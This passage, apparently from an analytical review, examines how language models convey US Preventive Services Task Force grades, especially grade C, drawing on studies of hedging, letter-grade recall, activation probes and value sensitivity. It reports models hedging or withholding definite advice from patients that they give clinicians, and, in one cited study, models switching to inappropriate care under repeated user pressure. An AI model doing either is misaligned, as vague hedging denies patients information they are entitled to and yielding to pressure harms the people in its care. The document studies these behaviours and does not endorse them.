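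The calculation assumes that people ask about all 142 recommendations equally often, which is the assumption most likely to fail outside the test. Real patients probably ask more about PSA tests and statins than about rarer services. If a fifth of their questions concerned grade C services, and models still hedged in 50.8 percent of answers, the ceiling on the share of hedged answers that concern grade C services would rise to 39 percent. At a hedging rate of 98 percent, it would be only 20.4 percent, barely above the share of all questions that concern those services. A patient who reads the whole answer may learn more, for instance if it explains that the average benefit is small, but the calculation covers only what the patient can infer from the hedge.

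The high concordance on grade C has a similar weakness. A program that answered every question by saying the decision is personal and worth discussing with a doctor would score 100 percent on grade C if the rater accepted such replies as matching a C. The models scored 91.8 and 94.9 percent. We should expect about the same scores from models that apply the grade correctly and from models that hedge regardless of the grade, so these results do little to tell the two apart.

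Agreement on C would mean more if the model also gave definite answers about services graded A, B or D. There are some signs of this in the second wave, where hedging fell and concordance on grade D rose from 61.7 to 82.7 percent. Johnson and Gaissmaier also had the models assign letter grades themselves, which tests more directly whether they can distinguish the grades.

### A lenient match and a broad hedge

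The match score is a weak check on hedging. In 2025 the rater counted 2,070 answers as matches. It placed only 78 answers outside the hedging category and wavered on 74, so at least 1,918 of the matches hedged. At most 224 of those were about a grade C service, because 28 models each answered eight such questions. Most of the answers counted as matching the Task Force in that wave therefore hedged about services that were not grade C.

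The test without the disclaimer supports the same conclusion. Hedging dropped by 34 percentage points, while concordance across the ten models rose only from 67.7 to about 70 percent. The top score was still 87.8 percent, but GPT-5.5 now had it, and Claude Opus 4.8 fell to 80.6 percent.

A two-way match is probably most lenient for a grade C. A hedged answer that dwells on benefits can pass as a B, as the one about breastfeeding did, and one that dwells on harms might pass as a D. Either could also pass as a C, because that grade leaves room for both benefits and harms. An answer that partly flattened the recommendation by leaning too far toward yes or no might still have counted as agreement, so high concordance on C doesn't show that the models avoided flattening.

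The hedging category may have the opposite fault of being too strict. Advising someone to see a doctor is not the same as refusing to recommend anything, and many answers do the first while still making recommendations. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026), an audit of mental health advice, collected 35,055 answers from 41 models and found that 85 percent advised consulting a professional. The answers also named an average of about 14 treatments or other resources each, and the models recommended the great majority of them. Many such answers could have been classed as hedges under Johnson and Gaissmaier's definition. They defend grouping referrals with refusals by arguing that a model that sends the user elsewhere for more information is not treating its own answer as definitive.

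In practice, their rater did not treat every referral as a hedge. When an imaginary pregnant woman asked about a syphilis test, Claude Opus 4.8 began with "Yes", mentioned the Task Force's grade A and explained the danger to the baby. It ended by suggesting she discuss it with her obstetric provider, but the rater still classed the answer as recommending the test. The 98 percent is therefore neither a simple count of answers that mention a doctor nor a count of evasive answers.

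It would help to know how people would have sorted the same answers. Johnson and Gaissmaier report high agreement between two readings by their rater, GPT-4.1 mini, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.89 and 0.96 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). This shows that the rater is consistent, but one that always mistook a mild referral for a hedge would be just as consistent. Johnson and Gaissmaier could not afford to pay experts to read thousands of answers, and they note that experts make mistakes too.

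Flathers and colleagues did compare a model's ratings with people's, on 200 answers from their study. The model labeled 85 percent of them as advising the reader to consult a professional, while the human coders labeled 74 percent that way. If GPT-4.1 mini had a similar tendency, the hedging rates would be somewhat too high. But two human coders agreed on only 77 percent of the answers, which is not much better than chance when most answers contain such advice, so human ratings are an uncertain standard for this question as well.

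Physicians also disagree when they rate health answers. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) examines their ratings in HealthBench, a test of models' answers to health questions. It finds that the odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when important information was missing, but no higher when the question had no clear answer in medicine. This suggests that human raters would agree more often if questions stated the person's age, risks and history.

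### Referral as proper caution

A good defense of the models' behavior is that a chatbot has not examined the user and may lack information about a symptom, an allergy or an earlier test that changes the advice. Even the breastfeeding statement, a grade B, includes a reminder for clinicians to "individualize decision-making to the specific patient or situation". On this view, sending people to a clinician is careful and leaves the decision with the patient.

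Johnson and Gaissmaier changed their account of the results partly because of this argument, which they credit to a reviewer. In the preprint, they had concluded that the models' departures from official guidance showed that the public still needs to be directed to authoritative sources. In the published article, they accept that an answer can agree with the Task Force in substance while avoiding a definite statement, and that this may suit a source with no authority of its own. They still worry that such answers create confusion where the Task Force has been clear. Nobody knows yet whether these answers lead people to seek more information or just leave them unsure.

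Developers may also train models to refer people onward. *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025) describes training a medical model by scoring its answers against checklists. In one example, a user wants a definitive statement about saffron tea for mild depression. An answer loses 10 points for claiming that the tea works as well as antidepressants and gains 6 for recommending a healthcare professional. Both rules seem sensible for that question, but if most checklists reward referrals, a model could learn to add one regardless of the question. This would work against the human preference for confident answers that Peters and Chin-Yee suspect contributes to overbroad summaries.

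Whether the defense succeeds depends on the grade, because the purpose of talking with a clinician changes with it. In *Collaboration and Shared Decision-Making Between Patients and Clinicians* (2022), the Task Force describes a role for shared decision-making at every grade. For an A or B, it lets patients decide whether to accept a service that the Task Force recommends for everyone in the group. For a C, it is "critical", because each patient must decide whether a small benefit is worthwhile. For a D or an I, clinicians should be ready to discuss the service if the patient asks.

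An answer about a grade A recommendation can be cautious without being vague. The answer about syphilis includes a referral, but only after telling the woman that she should have the test, so she can use the appointment to arrange it and ask about the result. "This is a personal decision to discuss with your doctor" is a reasonable start to an answer about colorectal screening for an 80-year-old, whose age group has a C. For a 60-year-old, whose age group has an A, the same sentence leaves out that the Task Force is highly certain of a substantial benefit, and he might put off the appointment because he thinks it matters little.

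The defense is weaker for grade D. PSA screening has a D for a 72-year-old man, though he is free to ask his doctor about it and the doctor should be prepared to discuss it. If the model tells him only to weigh the pros and cons with his doctor, he gets the answer that a 60-year-old should get, and may go to the appointment expecting an open choice. The model needs to tell him that the recommendation is against the test before suggesting that he talk it over.

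A referral is useful when it comes with the recommendation and gives the patient a reason to talk to a doctor. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) makes a similar distinction for uncertainty in general. A generic "please consult a doctor" scores 2 out of 5, naming the source of the uncertainty scores 3, and a full score requires separating what is established from what is not. For a grade C, the open questions would include how the patient feels about the harms and whether their own risk is higher than average, while for a grade A the only one may be whether the patient has an unusual medical reason to avoid the service.

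Cautious answers to patients can also omit a treatment that the models recommend to clinicians. Flathers and colleagues described each case to the models in the words of a clinician, a relative or the patient. The models advised consulting a professional in 95 percent of answers to relatives and patients, and in 66 percent of answers to clinicians. When asked simply what they would recommend for binge-eating disorder, the models recommended lisdexamfetamine, the only drug with US approval for the condition, in 92 percent of answers to clinicians but only 18 percent of answers to patients.

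This difference may help explain why GPT-5.2 was too firm about weak endoscopy recommendations while the models in Johnson and Gaissmaier's test hedged about strong ones. Maida and colleagues asked for the most appropriate management of a patient, as a doctor would, while Johnson and Gaissmaier's imaginary users asked about themselves. However, the two groups tested different models on different guidelines, and neither asked a model the same grade C question both as a doctor and as a patient.

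## Whether models can tell grade C from the other grades

A model may omit the "selectively" from a grade C recommendation, or hedge equally about every service, because it never learned which services have a C. It may also give the correct grade when asked but still write advice that doesn't reflect it. Better instructions for writing the answer may be enough to fix the second problem, but the first requires someone to give the model the grade.

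### Naming the letter

In the most direct test of this, Johnson and Gaissmaier gave each model a service and a population from the Task Force's website and told it to assign an A, B, C, D or I on the Task Force's scale. In 2025 the best of the 28 models, GPT-4.1, matched the official grade for 122 of the 142 recommendations (85.9 percent). In 2026 Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.5 each matched 134 (94.4 percent). The match rate across all models rose from 62.9 to 79.7 percent.

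Because 58 of the 142 are I statements, a program that always answered I would score 40.8 percent. Two of the 2025 models scored lower, Llama 3.3 8B at 31.7 percent and a Nemotron model from NVIDIA at 33.8 percent. A model that got every A, B, C and D right but never answered I would score 59.2 percent, not far below the 2025 median of 64.1 percent.

Most of the errors in both years fell on I statements. Johnson and Gaissmaier do not discuss grade C separately, and a high overall score doesn't show that a model can identify it, since a model that got all eight grade C letters wrong and everything else right would also score 134. That is unlikely, given where the errors fell. If most of a top model's eight errors were on I statements, at most three were on grade C, so the model got at least five of the eight grade C letters right.

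To tell C from the other grades, a model must also avoid giving a C to services that have another letter. Suppose a model labels all eight grade C services correctly but also gives a C to eight of the 58 I statements. It would still score 94.4 percent overall, yet half of its Cs would be wrong. A test of grade C should count how many of the model's Cs are correct as well as how many of the official Cs it finds.

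Even a perfect score would have limited meaning, because the letters are public and a model can learn which letter goes with a service without being able to explain why. The task also described the population in the Task Force's own terms, whereas a model has to work out which group applies when a patient mentions an age and a smoking history.

### From the letter to the advice

The stronger models did worse when they advised an imaginary patient about the same 142 services. The last column below comes from the test in which the user asked for non-binding, hypothetical advice:

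| Model | Year of test | Letter matched | Advice matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2025 | 85.9% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024 version) | 2025 | 81.7% | 55.5% |
| Nemotron Super 49B | 2025 | 33.8% | 59.4% |
| Llama 3.3 8B | 2025 | 31.7% | 49.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 94.4% | 81.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2026 | 94.4% | 75.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2026 | 81.0% | 70.9% |

GPT-4.1's advice matched 26 points less often than its letter grades did, even though the letter task had five options and the advice only had to pass a lenient two-way match. This is good evidence that a model can give a grade that its advice does not reflect. The two weakest models' advice matched more often than their letter grades, probably because vague advice can still count as a match, unlike a wrong letter.

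Johnson and Gaissmaier explain the gap by saying that assigning a letter leaves no room to hedge. But the letter task also specified the Task Force's scale, while the patient did not ask for any particular body's view, so some of the gap may come from models following other guidance.

Prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning closed the gap for the best model, GPT-5.5. Its advice matched in 404 of 421 answers (96.0 percent), slightly above its letter score, so it apparently already had most of the necessary information. Across the ten models, however, the rater still classed 72 percent of the answers to these prompts as hedges.

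The 2026 match rates for each grade imply that only about 1 percent of the mismatched advice was about grade C services, while about three quarters was about I statements. But hedged advice is easily scored as matching grade C, so a model could fail to convey the grade without lowering its score.

A much larger test also found that models recognize more guidance than they apply. In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026) extracted 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines and had a model write a conversation around each one. They then tested eight models on identifying the recommendation in a conversation and, in a separate task, on continuing a conversation in line with it. The models identified 71.1 to 89.6 percent of the recommendations but followed only 21.8 to 63.2 percent.

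GPT-5 and Llama 3 8B identified almost the same share of recommendations (79.5 and 79.4 percent), but GPT-5 followed 63.2 percent and Llama only 21.8 percent. Recognizing a recommendation already present in a conversation is easier than producing it unprompted, so a failure to use knowledge does not explain the whole gap between each model's two scores. Tan and colleagues scored whether models followed the recommended action, not whether they conveyed how strongly a panel recommended it.

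### Reading a grade from a model's activations

Researchers may be able to find information inside a model that it leaves out of its answers. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) searched 22 open-weight models, whose internal workings anyone can inspect, for information about the strength of the evidence behind medical claims. The models ranged from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters and included general, medical and reasoning models.

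As a model processes text, each of its layers turns the text into long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a formula that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to predict a label. Researchers fit the weights on labeled examples without changing the model. If the probe then works on new examples, the activations contain information about the label, though the model may not use that information when it generates text.

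Tayebi Arasteh collected 20,611 claims, each labeled as having high, moderate, low or very low support. He trained the probes on 14,425 of them and tested them on 3,093 others. The main measure was AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which for each label is the percent chance that a probe scores a random claim with that label higher than a random claim without it. Guessing scores 50 and a perfect probe scores 100. The median AUROC across the 22 models, averaged over the four labels, was 71.8, compared with 44.8 for probes trained on shuffled labels.

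The probes' median accuracy was 47.0 percent, slightly below the 48.5 percent they would score by always answering "low", the label of 1,501 of the 3,093 test claims. Tayebi Arasteh compares it instead with the 25 percent expected from guessing among four labels. AUROC is a better measure here because its chance level does not depend on how common each label is, and it indicates a real but modest signal.

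Tayebi Arasteh also asked the models to rate the evidence themselves, using the same four labels. Six of the 22 gave no usable ratings because they either gave nearly every claim the same label or ignored the format. The other 16 had a median accuracy of 22.2 percent. Adding eight labeled examples to the prompt did not help (21.8 percent). The rank correlation between the ratings and the labels was close to zero (−0.03 without examples and 0.08 with them, where 1 is perfect agreement).

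Tayebi Arasteh's own controls suggest that the probes detect the wording of the claims rather than information that the models have but do not express. A classifier that saw only the words and letter sequences in each claim scored 78.9, better than the probe for any of the models, and adding the activations to it helped in none of the 22 cases. The smallest model had the best probe, which would be odd if the probes were detecting medical knowledge.

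The signal did not carry over between grading systems either. Probes trained on claims from two systems and tested on a third had a median AUROC of 52.0, about the same as guessing. Tayebi Arasteh also shifted the activations of six models along the direction the probe associated with stronger evidence. This changed the certainty the models expressed no more than a shift in a random direction did. He concludes that the probes mostly detect the vocabulary of a claim.

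### How the labels treat a grade C

The labels limit what this study can show about grade C. Tayebi Arasteh converted each grading system to the same four levels, including 122 entries from the USPSTF:

| Task Force grade | Certainty behind the grade | Label in the study | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | High | High | 12 |
| B | High or moderate | Moderate | 35 |
| C | High or moderate | Low | 7 |
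| D | High or moderate | Very low | 19 |
| I | Low | Very low | 49 |

The label for C is wrong if it is supposed to describe evidence, because a C requires at least moderate certainty that the net benefit is small. A model that answered "moderate" about a grade C service could be describing the certainty correctly, but the study would count its answer as an error.

The "very low" label covers both grade D, which is a conclusion against a service, and grade I, which means no conclusion was reached. One of the D entries reads "Screening for genital herpes infection". This wording leaves unclear whether the model should rate the evidence that screening works or the evidence about screening in general. A model that replied that there is good evidence against the screening would be right about the recommendation, but its answer wouldn't match the label.

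The four levels therefore differ in three ways. Moving from A to C mainly reduces the size of the benefit, moving from C to D can change its direction, and moving from D to I removes the certainty. A probe trained on these labels would have to learn a mixture of all three, and its success would not show which of them it had found.

The coding also varies between grading systems. For the Community Preventive Services Task Force, a separate panel that assesses public health programs, a finding of insufficient evidence becomes "low", the same label as a USPSTF C. A strong finding against a program becomes "high", while a USPSTF D becomes "very low". This second inconsistency hardly matters because there are only two findings against a program, but 50 of the community panel's 224 entries are findings of insufficient evidence. Even a probe that detected insufficient evidence perfectly would score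 lower when moved from one panel to the other. The failure to carry over may come partly from the labels and not only from the models.

The study has almost no grade C data, only seven entries divided among the training, validation and test sets. As printed, its example of a grade C entry describes statins for adults aged 40 to 75 with risk factors but omits the ten-year cardiovascular risk, which decides whether the grade is a B or a C.

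By contrast, 19,870 of the graded claims (96 percent) are findings from single trials. A computer program had estimated each trial's risk of bias, and Tayebi Arasteh labeled the best-scoring quarter "moderate", the middle half "low" and the rest "very low". One such claim compares the roughness of polished and glazed surfaces. A specialist could not tell from that sentence alone where its trial ranked among 20,000 others, so the models' failure to do so is unsurprising.

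The study is still a useful warning about wording. If the words of a claim reveal its grade, a model can appear to recognize the strength of evidence when it is only recognizing a style of writing. The same problem affects tests that show models the text of a recommendation.

### Weak recommendations about the heart

The American Heart Association grades the strength of a recommendation separately from the evidence for it. Class 1 is a strong recommendation, 2a is moderate and 2b is weak, while class 3 means the treatment has no benefit or causes harm. A level from A to C describes the evidence, with A for several randomized trials and C for limited data or expert opinion.

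*Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* tested GPT-4o-mini on 2,581 of these recommendations. The model had to judge whether the evidence supported each one, answering yes, no or unknown. It was right 94.0 percent of the time, and 115 of its about 155 errors concerned class 2b.

Class 2b, like grade C, is a weak recommendation in favor of something, which a clinician may reasonably follow for one patient and not another. The main difference is that a 2b can rest on expert opinion alone. A 2b with level A evidence is close to a C, because the evidence is good but the case for acting is weak. A 2b with level C evidence is closer to an I statement, except that the heart association makes a recommendation where the USPSTF would decline to.

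Across all classes, 101 errors involved limited data or expert opinion and only three involved level A evidence. At least 60 of the 115 errors on class 2b must therefore have involved limited data or expert opinion, and at most three could have involved level A. So the clustering in 2b is weak evidence that models have trouble with a small but well-established benefit, which is what a grade C describes.

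The format may also have produced some of the errors. "Unknown" is a defensible answer when a panel has made a weak recommendation on limited data, but the answer key could count it as wrong.

GPT-4o-mini also rated the strength of each recommendation from 1 to 5. Its average rating was above 4.0 for classes 1 and 3, just under 4.0 for class 2a and about 3.6 for class 2b. These averages are in the right order but close together. Class 2b, the weakest, is less than half a point below class 2a, the moderate class, and still well above the middle of the scale, so a reader who saw only the 3.6 would probably take it for fairly strong support.

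Even a model that gets the order right could be relying on the wording. The heart association uses set phrases for each class, and the study's example says a heart scan "is reasonable", the phrase for class 2a. A model can rate that sentence from the phrase alone, without knowing anything about the trials. USPSTF recommendations contain similar clues, since "selectively offer" marks a C. A test of whether a model can judge a small benefit would have to remove those words.

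### Recalling, judging and conveying a grade

These results don't contradict each other, because they measure different abilities. GPT-5.5 was asked to recall the published grade for a named service and group, and it gave the right letter 94 percent of the time. The models in Tayebi Arasteh's study had to judge the evidence from a bare sentence, and they did no better than chance. The models also differed, since GPT-5.5 is a leading commercial model of 2026 and Tayebi Arasteh tested only open-weight models of up to 70 billion parameters.

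Stronger models too struggle to judge evidence from a question alone. The study that tested heart guidelines also asked GPT-5 questions from systematic reviews without showing it the reviews. GPT-5 named the right quality of evidence in 38.8 percent of cases. When the review had found too little evidence to answer the question, GPT-5 said so 37 percent of the time, which resembles the models' trouble with I statements in the letter task.

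The model's accuracy on the review questions rose from 59.1 percent for reviews with few citations to 79.1 percent for those with more than 100. This suggests that the model was recalling findings more than judging evidence, because a review's citation count doesn't make its evidence easier to weigh. Task Force recommendations are widely published, so models probably recall them better than most medical findings. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the review questions also rose, from 60.3 to 91.6 percent, when it could read the abstract.

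Conveying a grade is another separate ability. It means writing advice that lets a patient tell how large the benefit is, how sure the Task Force is of it, and whether everyone in the group should have the service. When Maida and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to consider the strength of the recommendation, its answers about endoscopy fitted that strength much better, which suggests that a model can often convey a grade but does not do so by default.

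The evidence so far suggests that leading models of 2026 can recall the letter grade for most of the eight grade C recommendations, and that the main risk is in the advice they give. This is an inference from overall scores and from results for other grades, because nobody has published a test that measures recall, judgment and advice for the same grade C services in the same models.

### An experiment to separate them

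A test of whether models can tell grade C from the other grades would give each model several tasks in separate conversations, so that one answer could not influence the next. To test recall, it would ask the model for the Task Force's letter grade for a service in a particular group of people. To test judgment, it would give the model a summary of the trials with the service's name removed, so that the model could not look up or remember the grade. The model would then rate the size of the net benefit and the certainty separately, because Tayebi Arasteh's labels mix the two.

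To measure conveying, the model would answer an ordinary patient's question. Readers would then guess the grade from the answer, after someone had removed any letter or quotation from the Task Force. If they guessed C as often for grade B services as for grade C services, the advice would not be conveying the difference. The model would also answer the same question with the correct grade and its definition in the prompt. Comparing the results would locate the fault:

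| Letter on request | Advice without the grade in the prompt | Advice with the grade in the prompt | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Misleading | Faithful | The model lacks the grade |
| Right | Misleading | Faithful | The model has the grade but does not use it |
| Right | Misleading | Misleading | The model does not express the grade well |

The judgment task would matter most for services that the Task Force has not graded or whose grades have changed since the model was trained. A model that can recall a C grade but cannot recognize a small, well-established benefit would probably repeat the old grade when new trials appear.

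Flathers and colleagues used part of this design for mental health. Besides collecting advice, they had 29 models rate every treatment on fixed lists for the same cases, using a seven-point scale. The lists included 139 medications and the option of taking none. Models mostly recommended treatments they rated well. But when asked about one type of treatment, such as medication, they more often named options, usually with conditions, that they had rated below zero as initial choices.

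That finding matters for grade C because patients tend to ask about a particular service, and the question alone may make a model more likely to recommend it. Flathers and colleagues deliberately had no answer key because experts disagree about many of the treatments. The Task Force's grades would provide one, so researchers could check the models' ratings against the grades as well as compare them with the advice.

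The small number of grade C recommendations would limit the experiment. Researchers could create more test cases from the eight by varying the patient's details near the grade boundaries, for example by asking about PSA testing at 69 and 70, or about colorectal screening at 75 and 76. A model that distinguishes the grades should change its advice at those ages and not between 62 and 63. But repeated questions about one service are not independent, and a model that handles the PSA test well may still fail on fall prevention.

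## Whether answers change with the patient's preferences

A model may correctly state that PSA testing has a grade C and still not apply the grade, which calls for advice that takes the patient's preferences into account. Suppose two 60-year-old men ask about the test, and only one of them thinks the benefit is worth the risk of impotence. If the model mentions each man's view but gives both the same advice, it has not applied the grade.

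Researchers can test whether a model's recommendation depends on the patient's preferences by changing only those preferences and checking whether the recommendation changes in the direction they imply. It should often change for a grade C service, but rarely for a grade A service, because few people's values would outweigh a substantial benefit. The closest published tests use other medical decisions.

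### Thirteen versions of the same patient

*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) uses two cases from the records of patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance program for people with low incomes. One patient was having chemotherapy and had no primary care doctor. The other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder.

Each case came in 13 versions. One stated no preference, and the other 12 added a sentence from the patient, such as "I prefer the safest option even if potential benefit is smaller." The sentences gave two opposite views on each of six subjects: autonomy, quality versus length of life, risk, the burden of treatment, cost, and natural remedies. Four models, acting as assistants to a physician, answered every version once, for a total of 104 trials. Each model rated how aggressive its recommendation was, from 1 (most conservative) to 5.

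Basu calculated four measures from the answers:

- The default value orientation is the model's average score when the patient states no preference. (Basu also recorded a default score for risk.)
- The value sensitivity index is the distance between the score with a preference and the score without one, divided by 4, the largest possible move on a five-point scale.
- The directional concordance rate is the share of preferences that moved the score the way Basu had predicted. It covers eight of the 12, because views on autonomy and burden should change the number of options or the simplicity of the plan, not how aggressive it is.
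- The value acknowledgment rate is the share of trials with a stated preference in which the model reported that it had acknowledged the preference.

Claude 4.5 Sonnet, for example, scored 2 on both cases when the patient stated no preference. When the patient wanted to live as long as possible despite side effects, its score moved by an average of two points, so the index was 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. Basu had predicted a rise, and this preference counted as concordant. When the patient strongly preferred natural approaches, the score stayed at 2, so the index was 0 and the preference counted against concordance.

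| Model | Default score | Sensitivity index | Average shift in points | Moved as predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.156 | 0.62 | 6 of 8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.177 | 0.71 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.130 | 0.52 | 5 of 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 0.274 | 1.10 | 8 of 8 |

The models acknowledged the patient's preference in every usable trial that contained one. This is weak evidence that they took it into account, since Basu's prompt included an instruction to integrate any stated preferences and compliance was self-reported. The scores moved by only about half a point to one point on average.

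These shifts are 13 to 27 percent of the largest possible move, not 3 to 7 percent as Basu describes them. The index, which runs from 0.13 to 0.27, already expresses each shift as a share of that move. Basu probably divided by 4 a second time, which gives the lower figures.

Even the figures of 13 to 27 percent understate the shifts, because they are measured against a four-point move. Only a model that started at one end of the scale could move that far, and none did. DeepSeek-R1 started at 3 and could move by at most two points, so its average shift of 1.1 was more than half of the maximum. For three of the preferences, its answer fell to 1.

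The misses also look less serious when examined individually. Across the four models, seven of the 32 predicted moves did not happen. In six of these the score stayed the same, and in one, from GPT-5.2, it moved in the wrong direction. In four of the six, Claude or Gemini already scored 2 and the patient wanted something more conservative, so the default may have suited those patients fairly well.

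This pilot has serious limits. Basu did not check the models' ratings against a clinician's judgment, and two models may use the same scale differently, so a 3.5 from GPT-5.2 and a 2 from Claude could describe similar advice. With only one run per version, a one-point shift could be due to chance. Neither of the tested cases concerned a grade C preventive service, although the 22 cases Basu prepared included some on preventive screening.

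The aggressiveness score is also poorly suited to grade C recommendations. The most relevant of the 12 statements is probably the one from a patient who wants to hear all the options and decide alone. That statement did not change GPT-5.2's score, but a good answer to that patient would differ in what it explains, which the score does not measure.

### Six changes to the prompt

Basu then tried six ways to make GPT-5.2 more responsive, using only the case of the patient with chest discomfort:

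| Change | Sensitivity index | Moved as predicted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.167 | 4 of 8 |
| List the patient's values before recommending | 0.146 | 4 of 8 |
| Score each option against several criteria | 0.229 | 5 of 8 |
| Explain what the opposite values would change | 0.229 | 4 of 8 |
| Give examples of how values should shift advice | 0.229 | 4 of 8 |
| Send the recommendation to an ethics critic | 0.167 | 4 of 8 |
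| Report the model's own default values first | 0.229 | 5 of 8 |

None of the effects was statistically significant. The rise from 0.167 to 0.229 amounts to three extra points across 12 preferences, and concordance increased by one preference.

The critic could not have helped, because Basu recorded its comments but never passed them back to the model. This row therefore shows how much scores can vary between runs. The model received the original prompt a second time, and two of its 13 scores differed. The other five changes altered between two and five scores each, so much of their apparent effect could be the same variation. Basu concludes that prompts alone are unlikely to solve the problem, but a test this small cannot rule out a useful effect. Maida and colleagues got a large improvement from one instruction, but they were changing how firmly GPT-5.2 worded its advice, not what it advised.

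### Inferring priorities from choices

In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, a second group (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) built a test, VALUEPRISM, that infers a model's values from its choices instead of asking it to rate itself. The test has 50 cases, each with two medically reasonable options that serve different values. In one case, the choice is whether to hold a psychiatric patient in hospital against their will.

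The test uses four values from medical ethics: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (treating people fairly). Physicians reviewed a label for each option, which showed whether it promotes a value (+1), violates it (−1) or does neither (0). Subtracting the second option's labels from the first's gives a difference, Δ, for each value. Chandak and colleagues then looked for the four weights, w, that best fit a model's choices across all the cases:

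log(p / (1 − p)) = w_A Δ_A + w_B Δ_B + w_N Δ_N + w_J Δ_J

Here p is the proportion of times the model chooses the first option. Suppose that option promotes autonomy but violates nonmaleficence, and the second does the reverse, so the differences are +2 for autonomy and −2 for nonmaleficence. If the model's weights were 0.5 for autonomy and 0.25 for nonmaleficence, the right-hand side would be 0.5 and the model would choose the first option about 62 percent of the time. A model that repeatedly chooses the option that follows the patient's wishes, even when it violates other values, gets a high weight for autonomy.

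A final step converts the weights into shares that add up to 100 percent. This magnifies differences. In this example, autonomy has twice the weight of nonmaleficence but would get a share 2.6 times as large.

In January 2026, twelve models answered each case ten times. Twenty-five American physicians answered each case once. The table gives the pooled physicians and some of the models, including a newer one from OpenAI that Chandak and colleagues tested in July:

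| Decision-maker | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians, pooled | 43.7% | 28.6% | 14.8% | 12.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.2% | 35.5% | 22.2% | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 28.6% | 15.8% | 11.1% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.5% | 21.8% | 52.6% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 67.6% | 12.1% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.0% | 68.7% | 13.3% | 5.9% |

The models differed from one another about as much as the physicians did. Eight of the original twelve were no further from the pooled physicians than most individual physicians were, while GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro were further away. The gap on autonomy is wider than this comparison suggests. All twelve models gave autonomy a smaller share than the pooled physicians did, and six gave it a smaller share than any of the 25 physicians, whose figures ranged from 16.7 to 81.3 percent.

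This matters for grade C because every case in VALUEPRISM states what the patient or the family wants. A low share for autonomy means the model often recommended something other than what they wanted when another value was at stake. Still, the models' explanations mentioned on average 86 percent of the values at stake, weighting the two options equally, before settling on one. This resembles Basu's finding that acknowledging a preference is easier than acting on it.

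The median model also chose the same option in at least nine runs out of ten for 82 percent of cases. The physicians disagreed with one another far more, and in 24 of the 50 cases no more than 70 percent of them chose the same option. The models were no less consistent on the cases that divided the physicians most.

When Chandak and colleagues reversed value statements in the cases, so that a patient who had preferred one treatment now preferred the other, three models departed from their usual choice 23 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent when the case was repeated unchanged. The models were responding to what patients wanted, though most of their recommendations stayed the same. The physicians did not answer the reversed cases, so it is unclear how often doctors would have changed their recommendations.

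The exact shares are uncertain. When eight physicians labeled the options again, pairs of them agreed on only 59 percent of the labels. With the new labels, only six of the twelve models kept the same top value. The ranking of models by distance from the physicians changed less, and GPT-5.2 was still among the furthest. The physicians were volunteers, mostly from academic medical centers, and other physicians might weigh autonomy differently.

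### When the advice should stay the same

A model can be right to change its answer only slightly when the patient's preferences change. Chest discomfort, for example, may need prompt attention whether or not the patient likes natural remedies. When Chandak and colleagues built their test, physicians reviewed 110 candidate cases and rejected 60. One common reason was that the decision depended mainly on clinical evidence rather than the patient's values. Basu had no physicians answer the same cases as the models, so there is no standard for how much a score should have changed.

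Models can also defer too easily to what users want. In *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026), simulated parents, pet owners and adult children asked for care that clinical sources showed to be worse for the patient. Most models rarely switched from appropriate to inappropriate advice in their first answer, with rates of 2.3 to 8.1 percent. When the users kept asking, the switching rate by the fifth exchange was 10 to 51 percentage points higher than in conversations where the user followed up without asking for anything in particular. Claude Sonnet 5's rate rose from 7.1 percent in the first answer to 42.0 percent in the second and 70.2 percent by the fifth.

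Basu scored only first answers, so the modest shifts in that test may not last through a longer conversation. A high sensitivity index could also come from a model that agrees with whatever the user wants. To tell responsiveness from agreement, researchers would need to test the same preferences with a grade A or D service, where the advice should mostly stay the same.

Fear is harder to classify. In *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations*, Narayan, Mariajoseph and colleagues (2026) gave three models 67 real cases of unruptured brain aneurysms and added statements that the patient was anxious about treatment or about going without it. Most recommendations stayed the same, but 10 moved toward the hospital specialist team's decision and 18 moved away from it. Narayan and colleagues treat the moves away as clinically harmful. But the specialists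 had not weighed the anxiety, because the researchers added it, and dread of an operation can be a legitimate reason to choose observation when the decision is close.

The argument that facts should outweigh preferences is weakest for a grade C, because the Task Force has already found the average net benefit small enough for preferences to matter. The argument still applies to parts of the decision. A 50-year-old who is eager to take aspirin but has a high risk of bleeding should hear that this risk counts heavily against it. If the same person had a low bleeding risk and disliked daily pills, that dislike could reasonably be enough to decide against aspirin.

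### How a default lean settles a close decision

Many people will ask "Should I take aspirin?" and state no preference at all. Whatever the model then recommends depends on the evidence and on its own default. We can picture the recommendation as a sum of three parts: what the evidence favors, what the patient prefers and which way the model leans. The numbers below are invented for illustration, and a positive total means "take it":

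| Situation | Evidence | Patient's preference | Model's lean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade A, no stated preference | +5 | 0 | −1 | +4 |
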